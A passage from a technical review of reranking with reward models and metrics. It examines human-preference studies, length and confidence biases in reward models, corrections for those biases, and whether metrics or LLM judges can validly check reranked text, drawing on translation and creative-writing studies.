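The readers' 74.5% preference was for texts from beam search. Reranking 20 complete texts scored slightly lower on MAUVE, and readers did not judge its output.

The readers also compared RankGen's text only with one ordinary sample, so they might have preferred text chosen from a pool by almost any sensible method. Choosing by word overlap with the opening, which needs no training, achieved more than a third of RankGen's reranking gain on MAUVE and matched RankGen's score for two of the eight combinations of generator and source. One of those was GPT-2 medium continuing books, where readers preferred RankGen's beam-search text 80% of the time. A blind comparison with the word-overlap pick would have shown how much of that preference depended on a learned scorer.

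The preference for RankGen's picks fell from 81% with the weaker generator to 68% with the stronger one. This may be because the stronger model's ordinary samples had fewer obvious faults for RankGen to avoid. The gap could also partly reflect differences between readers, since a different group judged each generator. With 100 pairs per generator, the 13-point gap is only just statistically significant.

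The two generators, GPT-2 from 2019 and the T5 model from 2021, lacked the training that makes current models follow instructions, and their text often drifted off topic. A scorer that mainly detects off-topic text may improve a current model's output very little, so the 74.5% figure doesn't show how much reranking would help today.

### LitBench: from Reddit votes to generated stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on newer generators. Its labels came from a section of Reddit where users write stories from a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. For each pair of stories with the same prompt, the one with more votes counts as better.

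Votes also depend on how long a story has been online, so the researchers used only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with a gap of less than 25%. In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

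The best scorer, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs. The best untrained LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched them on 73%.

The researchers then checked the reward model on new stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ranked them with the reward model. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The 46 participants were online crowd workers from the United States and the United Kingdom.

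Readers chose the top-scoring story 57% of the time and the bottom-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted their choices no better than chance. Fein and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit votes carries over to new, machine-written stories, but they add that disagreement of about 40% leaves much room for improvement.

The fall from 78% to 57% is partly because the researchers measured different things. The Reddit labels combine many people's votes and exclude close results. The 57% is a share of individual choices, and readers often disagree about stories. If 70% of readers prefer the better story in a typical pair, even a scorer that always picks the better story agrees with only 70% of choices. Crowd workers may also like different stories from Reddit voters.

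But the online study should have been easier in another respect. It compared the scorer's highest and lowest choices from a list of 64, while a reranker normally has to make much finer distinctions. A small preference between these extremes is a poor sign for the reranker's ability to choose among the stories near the top.

### How small is a 57% preference?

The normal model used earlier gives a rough answer. Let $\rho$ be the within-prompt correlation between the score and one reader's impression of a text. As before, the top score averages $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom score is equally far below it. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$, then approximately

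$$P(\text{top beats ordinary}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\, m_N}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{top beats bottom}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\rho\, m_N}{\sqrt{2-2\rho^2}}\right).$$

For N = 64, the formulas give these win rates:

| Correlation with one reader | Top beats an ordinary text | Top beats the bottom text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.28 | 68% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 81% | 97% |

In *LitBench*, readers chose the top-scoring story over the bottom-scoring one 58% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06 between the scores and readers' preferences. In *WebGPT*, readers preferred the top-scoring answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. With that correlation, *LitBench* readers would have chosen the top-scoring story 83% of the time.

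The middle column is the relevant one for a user of a reranker, because without reranking they would get an ordinary text, not the worst of 64. The model's estimate is that readers would choose the LitBench reranker's story over an ordinary one about 54% of the time. The true figure could differ, because the model assumes that the scorer recognises good and bad stories equally well. The win rate could be close to 50%, which is no advantage, if the scorer mainly recognises bad stories, and could approach 58% if it mainly recognises good ones.

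The study is also small. Each prompt contributed at least 10 judgements of the same two stories, which provide much less independent evidence than the same number of judgements of different pairs would. With only 40 prompts, a few unusual pairs could move the result by several points.

### Professional writers and edited drafts

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) reports a more favourable result with professional writers. Its test, unlike the others, included a random choice from the candidates as a baseline.

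Their scorer learned from only 1,000 paragraphs that language models wrote and trained writers edited, far fewer examples than LitBench had. It learned to rank the edited version of each paragraph above the original and to predict a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version.

The candidates were revisions of the same draft rather than separate attempts at the task. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts of fiction, non-fiction or marketing text. A version of the same model, trained to imitate the writers' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded revisions that scored below the draft. Each test set contained the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision. Nine professional writers took part, and three of them ranked each set. The paper does not describe the test as blind.

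| Version | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Editing alone improved the mean rank by 0.17, and choosing the highest-scoring revision improved it by a further 0.51. Most of the gain therefore came from the scorer. The random revision was a strong baseline because it had already passed the filter. If the scores have any value, the advantage over a random choice from all 20 revisions would be larger.

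The highest-scoring revision had the best mean rank for both generators and all three kinds of text. Its lead was larger for fiction than for non-fiction, and larger for GPT-4o than for Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this is because the scorer's training data were mostly fiction and included no text by Llama.

The paper's abstract reports that experts preferred the scorer's selections 66% of the time. Elsewhere the paper describes this figure as the overall agreement between the scorer and the experts, and its analysis of agreement covers all pairs of the three versions, including those with the first draft. The figure is therefore not a win rate over a random revision. The mean ranks imply that the top revision beat the other two versions roughly 70% of the time on average, but they do not show how often it beat the random revision alone.

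Writers were more likely to prefer the higher-scoring text when the gap between the two scores was larger. An individual writer preferred it only 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 points or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. If a scorer gives few ties, unlike Landesberg's judge, a developer could therefore check or discard choices that depend on a small difference.

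The scorer may have succeeded partly because its training labels came from edits by people with a similar background to the nine readers, who were writers from leading creative-writing programmes. It did much worse at predicting the general public's preferences. On pairs of texts from Chatbot Arena, it agreed with 51% of the votes, which is about chance. No scorer in that comparison reached 60%, so the votes are probably noisy, but a reranker that suits professional writers may still pick text that other readers like no better.

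### Tests that stop short of readers

Unlike these studies, many recent studies of reranking use an automatic judge instead of people. *PaTaRM* (2025) tested rerankers for chat by generating eight answers per prompt with GPT-4o-mini or the smaller Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-4B, its reward model raised the win rate on one test by 5.33 points over a conventional reward model trained on the same data. But GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the picks.

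*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that results had not clearly levelled off at the pool sizes it tested. The study had no human evaluation, which the researchers list as a limitation because it left them less able to tell how far the reranker was exploiting the metrics.

*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) includes a human study that comes close to testing whether readers prefer a reranker's choices. Bilingual speakers graded 200 English-to-Chinese translations from each of two models, an existing 7-billion-parameter model and a version of it calibrated with estimates of translation quality. The calibrated model won 106 comparisons and lost 32, which suggests that quality estimates can capture something readers value. However, calibration changed the generator, so the study does not show whether readers would prefer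 translations selected from the original model's output.

In *StoryAlign* (2026), reward models chose the best of 16 stories, and an automatic method graded their choices. In a separate check, that method agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94% of pairs in which language models had written both stories. This strongly supports using the method when differences are clear, but one of 16 similar stories may be better than the others in ways that those pairs did not test. According to the paper, its own reward model predicts general preferences well, but finding the single best story among good and similar ones "remains a challenge".

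## Does the score measure quality or something that goes with it?

Most scores measure both quality and features that go with it. A reward model learns to use any feature that helps predict which answer people preferred, whether or not it is the reason they preferred it. If the better answers in the training data are also longer, a model that scores longer answers higher will get many comparisons right. Features that predict people's preferences without being the reason for them are called shortcuts.

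The best-known shortcut is length, which tends to go with quality because a fuller answer usually takes more words. Headings, lists and bold type can become shortcuts if strong models use them more than weak ones. A confident tone can also become a shortcut, as can the writing habits of a model family whose answers often won in the training data. Freedom from errors is part of quality, but it works like a shortcut if a scorer gives all correct and fluent texts nearly the same score.

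### Why similar candidates expose a shortcut

Suppose a scorer adds something for length to an otherwise perfect measure of quality:

$$S = Q + bL.$$

Here $Q$ is quality, $L$ is length and $b$ is the weight on length. If quality and length vary independently among the candidates for a prompt, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_L$, the within-prompt correlation between score and quality is

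$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + b^2\sigma_L^2}}.$$

If $b\sigma_L$ is 0.3, the correlation is 0.96 when the candidates come from a mixture of strong and weak models and $\sigma_Q$ is 1. If they all come from one generator and $\sigma_Q$ is 0.2, it falls to 0.55, and at 0.1 it is 0.32. The weight on length is the same in all three cases, but the differences in quality become too small to outweigh it. A preference for length that does little harm on a benchmark of mixed models can therefore decide many of a reranker's choices among one generator's outputs.

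### Length bias in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, an 8-billion-parameter model released with RewardBench 2, and an older model based on DeBERTa. (Fein also led the LitBench study.) The researchers used a small generator, Llama 3.2 1B, to write 64 answers to each prompt, then correlated score with length among the answers to the same prompt.

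On 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday chatbot requests, the average correlations between score and length were small, ranging from −0.06 to 0.17. In the normal model used earlier, with $\rho$ now standing for this correlation, the top-scoring candidate is longer than its pool's average by $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations. With 64 candidates and a correlation of 0.17, that is 0.4 standard deviations, or 40 words if lengths in the pool have a standard deviation of 100 words.

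Pooling all the prompts makes the bias look worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pooled correlation has an average size of 0.32, about three times the within-prompt average of 0.10 for the same reward models and prompts.

A correlation with length may be harmless, since the longer answers may be better. Fein and colleagues therefore ran a test that held correctness fixed. For each GSM8K problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of that correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. A scorer that ignores padding should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

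All five reward models failed this test. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The researchers link this drop to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. Because the padding nearly tripled the answer's length, the test probably exaggerates how often length would change the choice in an ordinary pool.

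### Confidence, agreement and familiar style

In the same study, Fein and colleagues found a strong bias against expressions of doubt. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. A reranker with this bias would tend to discard the candidates that most accurately express the generator's uncertainty.

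Reward models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, the models preferred a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user had suggested it.

To measure a preference for one model's style, the researchers calculated how much more typical a text is of that model than of others. If $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability per byte that language model $m$ gives to answer $y$, the measure is

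$$\Delta s_m = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x),$$

where the median covers nine other language models. The correlations between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

These results give little support to the idea that reward models favour text resembling that of their own model family. Scores from all five reward models, including two built on Llama 3.1, correlated most strongly with resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B. Scores from the reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.17 with the style of Llama 3.1 and only 0.06 with that of its own base model. The correlations pool texts from many prompts and 24 generators and do not separate style from quality, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may simply have been better than average.

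### WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench tests what remains when most of these clues are removed. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, covering 51 kinds of writing in eight genres. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt.

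Eleven trained annotators then scored the responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and fit to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
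| Fourteen LLM judges | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The last three scorers are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for generative reward models comes from one model in one language. The average of all six generative results is 64.6%, so the advantage over standard reward models is 12 points, not 29. Reasoning does not fully explain this advantage. Two of the generative models have 7 billion parameters and use the same RM-R1 method, but their English results differ by 25 points. Among the LLM judges, those that reason at length did no better than the others.

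Two of the standard reward models, the mathematics model AceMath-7B and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Gemma, have almost identical English results. Their averages match to the decimal, and so do their figures in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, they are 48.0% and 49.0%. The match looks like a copying error. Leaving out either row would raise the average for standard reward models only from 52.7% to 53.5%, but the published table can't show how each model really did in English.

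The large differences in accuracy between genres are based on very few texts. Ying and colleagues report accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%, both from Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, so these two are probably 2 and 9 correct out of 11. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give a result at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time, and the reward-model table alone has 112 such cells. The two scores also come from different reward models, so they don't show how much any one model's accuracy varies.

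The low count conflicts with the paper's statement that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language. The 51 categories would need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, but there are only 600.

Results for a whole language are much more reliable. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so the reward model that scored 62.6% in English was clearly better than chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is clearly worse than chance, so it tended to prefer the texts that the annotators rated lower. Formatting is one possible reason, though the study did not test this. The guidelines told annotators to give low scores to texts that followed a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, and a judge that favors such formatting would often disagree with them.

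The lengths match only roughly. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians, 962 and 792, are closer. Always choosing the longer text might have beaten several of the scorers, but the paper doesn't report this baseline. Length could also account for some of the 81.8%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors. They did not test the same scorers on comparable pairs that still contained errors, so their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. They cite accuracies of 95% on RewardBench, but it has different prompts and kinds of answers.

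The result is still a bad sign for reranking prose. The filtering left out texts that the annotators rated about equally, and the average gap in the English pairs was 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A reranker usually chooses between texts that come from one generator and are closer in quality than that. However, the scorers date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### How well do corrections work?

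*CoLD* (2025) describes methods that correct for length by subtracting a fixed penalty per word, training a separate component to absorb the effect of length, or estimating the average score at each length and subtracting it. Fein and colleagues tested two corrections on their pools of 64, including the last of these methods, which is called post-hoc reward calibration.

The other was their own. They took the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt and averaged the reward model's internal vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$ associated with length. Scaling $p$ to length 1 and removing it from an answer's vector $h$ gives

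$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

and the reward model calculates its score from $h'$.

The table shows within-prompt correlations between score and length on the AlpacaEval prompts. The last two columns give the win rate of the corrected reranker's picks against the uncorrected reranker's, according to an automatic judge, before and after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
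|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 model | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts it left three of the five reward models with a larger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers.

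The formula for prompt averages and deviations suggests why. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 points per 100 words across all prompts, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words removes the pooled trend but leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt. Comparing the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest avoids this problem because all four share the same prompt.

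Removing the direction worked better, but the gains were small. On 807 GSM8K problems, it raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model, and accuracy for the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. For the RewardBench 2 model, the correction almost eliminated the correlation with length, but the model's picks on AlpacaEval became worse. Lamparth and colleagues report the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

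Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty proportional to each answer's length. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The language model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words. Results varied a lot across the four training runs, and the 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%.

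They also found that flattering answers tended to be shorter. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore push a reranker towards flattering answers, although nobody has tested this with best-of-N.

### When readers want the longer text

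Length and formatting are sometimes part of what readers want. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a detailed explanation needs more words than a slogan. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed in *UniCreative* that models trained by reinforcement learning tend to make long stories too short and short pieces too long. They therefore penalise long stories that fall below a minimum length and short pieces that exceed a maximum, instead of penalising length everywhere.

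Removing length from the score can make it worse at predicting preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who tried two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length. Both corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Training against a reward model doesn't always lead to long answers either. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a language model wrote 668 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval before this training, 400 after training on mathematics prompts, and 729 when trained on chat prompts instead. The paper argues that length alone does not explain the improvement in open-ended answers, because its AlpacaEval results already control for length.

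By a reasonable standard, length should affect the score only as much as it affects the text's quality for its intended readers. Fein and colleagues use a version of this standard for mathematics, in which the score should not depend on length when correctness is the same. A developer needs quality labels to apply the standard to essays and stories.

### Tests for shortcuts

The simplest check is to correlate score with length within each pool and average the correlations. The same check works for any feature that software can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

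If the candidates have quality labels, the developer can estimate how far the score follows length among texts of equal quality. Write $r_{SL}$, $r_{SQ}$ and $r_{QL}$ for the within-prompt correlations between score, quality and length. The partial correlation is

$$r_{SL \cdot Q} = \frac{r_{SL} - r_{SQ}\, r_{QL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SQ}^2)(1-r_{QL}^2)}}.$$

If score has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.3 with quality, and quality has a correlation of 0.2 with length, the partial correlation between score and length controlling for quality is 0.47, so quality explains very little of the link. If the quality labels are noisy, controlling for them removes too little of the effect of quality, and a link that is due to quality can look like a length bias.

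Another check is to measure accuracy on pairs of candidates whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. Lower accuracy on these pairs may mean that the scorer relied on length, or that texts of similar length are closer in quality. It helps to divide the remaining pairs by whether the better text is longer or shorter. If a scorer gets 80% right when the better text is longer and 45% when it is shorter, length is affecting its choices. RM-Bench includes comparisons in which the worse answer has the more attractive length or formatting.

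Some evaluations adjust for length statistically instead. The benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model that turns pairwise verdicts into scores for whole systems. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this to show that its training method's lead over two others did not come from longer answers. The adjustment suits comparisons between systems, but Fein and colleagues warn that an adjustment learned across all prompts may fail when comparing candidates for a single prompt, as calibration did.

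Edits provide more direct evidence, because the developer decides what changes. In the example about the sky, candidate A begins "Air scatters blue sunlight much more than red." Adding "I think" at the start changes the tone but not the explanation, so the score should barely move. Swapping "blue" and "red" in that sentence makes the explanation false without changing its length or tone, so the score should fall sharply. The top two scores in that pool were 0.8 apart, so a change in tone that moves a score by more than that could decide which text wins.

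Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) that used rewrites of equal length to test one of the Skywork reward models. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 of the 17 features examined, even though a leading LLM judge judged those 10 to make the text worse. They included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit relied on another model's judgment of what was worse, but readers are unlikely to want any of these three. When a language model produces the rewrites, someone should check a sample, since a rewrite meant to change only the style can easily change the content too.

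The last check is to compare the reranker with a rule that always picks the longest candidate. Such a rule can do well. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a language model told to prefer longer answers matched about 57% of human votes in Chatbot Arena. The Reddit votes behind LitBench also favoured longer stories. In the normal model, always picking the longest text has a recovery of $r_{QL}$. If that is 20% and the reranker recovers 22%, the reranker adds almost nothing to a word count. A rule that picks the shortest candidate is also worth testing, since several newer reward models penalise length.

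## Can another model or metric check the reranker in place of readers?

Another model can replace readers only if its mistakes are mostly unrelated to the reranker's. Readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a metric or an LLM judge to grade the texts a reranker picks. But a reranker tends to pick texts it overrates, and a checker with similar training data or the same base model will probably overrate many of them too, which makes the measured gain larger than the real one.

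### How shared errors inflate the gain

Let the reranker's score be $S = Q + e$ and the checker's score $C = Q + f$, where $Q$ is quality and the errors $e$ and $f$ do not depend on it. In the normal model used earlier,

$$\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(e,f)}{\sigma_Q^2},$$

where $\operatorname{cov}(e,f)$ is the covariance of the two errors within a prompt. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 within prompts, both errors have one of 0.20, and the reranker chooses from four candidates:

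| Checker | Correlation between errors | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Related model | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.138 |
| The reranker itself | 1 | 0.046 | 0.230 |

All three checkers are equally accurate on ordinary texts, but the related one triples the apparent gain. With enough prompts, an unrelated checker can measure the average gain correctly even if it is quite inaccurate.

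The related checker overstates the gain most when the candidates are similar in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.50, it would overstate the gain by only 8%.

### Metrics and people disagree about reranked translations

Machine translation provides the best evidence, because the field has many automatic metrics and also pays people to grade translations.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, studied metrics that score a translation using only the source text, without a human translation for comparison. They argue that such a metric is equivalent to a translation system, because one can search for the text it scores highest. No other system can score higher on that metric than one that outputs this text.

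One of these metrics, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. In one German example, a man is not ill but has quite a hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and a translation that gave the man a "powerful cat" scored −0.4, higher than the −1.6 for the correct human translation.

Deutsch and colleagues also reranked the output of a 2019 translation system with COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings. From German to English, this gave a COMET-QE score of 0.478, 38% above the best entry in that year's translation competition. But the reranked translations often scored average or worse on metrics that compare a translation with a human-written one. They had no human ratings of these translations, so this is indirect evidence.

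In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) reranked up to 200 candidate translations with COMET-QE. They graded the picks with COMET, a closely related metric that also uses a human translation, and also had people rate the translations from 1 to 5. The baseline was beam search, the standard search for the most probable translation.

| Test | COMET, baseline | COMET, reranked | Human rating, baseline | Human rating, reranked |
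|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| English–French, small model | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

COMET rose in all four tests and the human rating fell in all four, though in one case by only 0.01.

A reranker that combined four metrics with the translation model's own probabilities did better. Human raters scored its picks above the baseline in every test, and the difference was significant for the two small models. For English–Russian, experts also marked individual errors and found 288 major or critical ones in the baseline translations, 334 in COMET-QE's picks and 186 in the combined reranker's. COMET scores rose by 0.085 for COMET-QE's picks and by 0.108 for the combined reranker's, so they gave little indication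 that COMET-QE's picks were worse than the baseline and the combined reranker's much better.

These results do not show that COMET-QE is worse than a random choice. Beam search usually gives a better translation than a random sample, so a reranker's pick can be better than a random one and still be worse than the beam search output.

### A different metric may share the same bias

A common precaution is to grade the picks with a metric that the reranker did not use. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. The language model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 translations of each passage, and a metric chose one. Some metrics scored each translation directly. Others were used in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the translation most similar, on average, to all the others. Raters then marked errors in translations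 of 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

Outputs picked by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next token at each step. In four cases, raters found the picks significantly worse even though other neural metrics had scored them significantly better.

In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, both picked a translation in which the seller has no stock. A rater marked serious accuracy errors in it, but checking either metric's pick with the other would have revealed no problem. Two other metrics, COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL, scored this translation below the greedy one.

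Disagreement between metrics can therefore be a warning. Choosing translations with MetricX-QE, which works without a human translation, raised the average XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 84.4 but lowered COMET22 from 85.2 to 84.4. Scores from metrics that count shared words or characters fell much further. But a fall in word overlap does not prove that quality fell. In the English–Russian test by Fernandes and colleagues, the combined reranker lowered BLEU from 23.9 to 22.4 but greatly reduced the number of serious errors.

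Combining metrics also improved the choice of translation. The best method ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and picked the candidate with the best average rank. The raters judged its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric has its own biases, which partly cancel in the average.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that because newer language models are already fluent, the metric's mistakes about accuracy now decide the result. Their study used one generator and only one rater per translation, so it is weak evidence about any particular metric.

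Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, compared individual translations chosen by COMET with greedy ones to see where the distortion arises. For English to Chinese, COMET and a character-overlap metric agreed on whether a translation had improved in about 63% of cases. The conflict between their averages came mainly from a minority of translations that COMET scored as better and the overlap metric did not. Choosing translations with BLEURT, another neural metric, distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly.

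The proposed correction learns to predict the score of the reranker's metric from the scores of several other metrics. It is trained on translations from systems that did not use the reranker's metric. The predicted score then replaces the original one for the reranked translations. On human-rated translations from 2024, the correction ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. Because it depends on other metrics, it would not remove a bias that they all share.

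### Translation competitions in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the main translation competition warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking, and say that the official ranking will rely on people instead (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They combined trained metrics with two LLM judges, partly to reduce this bias, but some competitors had used the same judging method to tune their systems.

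Trained metrics and LLM judges could rate the same systems very differently. For English to Egyptian Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. All three trained metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but both LLM judges rated Gemini higher, one by 84.5 to 75.0. The scores alone do not show which ratings were right, or whether either system had been tuned to a metric.

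The organisers could not afford to have people evaluate every system, so they also used the automatic scores to select about 18 for each language pair. A system that scored well only because of metric bias could therefore take another system's place in the human evaluation.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that, with a different kind of reranker, votes from comparisons between candidates correlated much better with human judgements than standard ways of choosing by a metric. This is the team's claim about its own system.

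### LLM judges as checkers

A general-purpose LLM judge is not necessarily independent. Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family. There was little evidence of this preference in the reward models discussed in the previous section, so the preference may depend on the kind of scorer.

Pombal and colleagues also used two small LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose translations from Chinese to English. Higher scores are better for all three checkers in the table:

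| Translations chosen by | Prometheus 2 score | InstructScore score | COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 |

Each judge's scores rose a lot for its own picks and much less for the other judge's picks, while COMET scores fell for both. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the small gains were real.

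Long texts are a harder test for LLM judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which compares LLM judges with experts. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 450 in seven earlier benchmarks. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the experts. For creative writing and medical reviews, the judge had to pick the better of two texts. For reasoning, it had to decide whether the final answer was correct.

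| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews | Reasoning | Reasoning, with reference material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 53.9% | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 41.1% | 70.9% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 46.1% | 59.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 50.6% | 61.7% | 82.3% |

The creative-writing texts are a sample from WritingPreferenceBench, where older judges averaged 54%. These newer judges did only slightly better, if at all. The sample has 526 texts, or 263 pairs, so guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%. GPT-5.2's result could have come from guessing. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

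Giving the judge a list of criteria did not reliably help. On the creative-writing pairs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 52.7% to 57.2% but made almost no difference to the other three judges. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by structure, criteria raised its accuracy from 41.9% to 71.5%, but criteria and reference material together lowered it to 15.5%. Results for a model with one set of instructions may not carry over to another set, so a developer has to validate the exact judging instructions.

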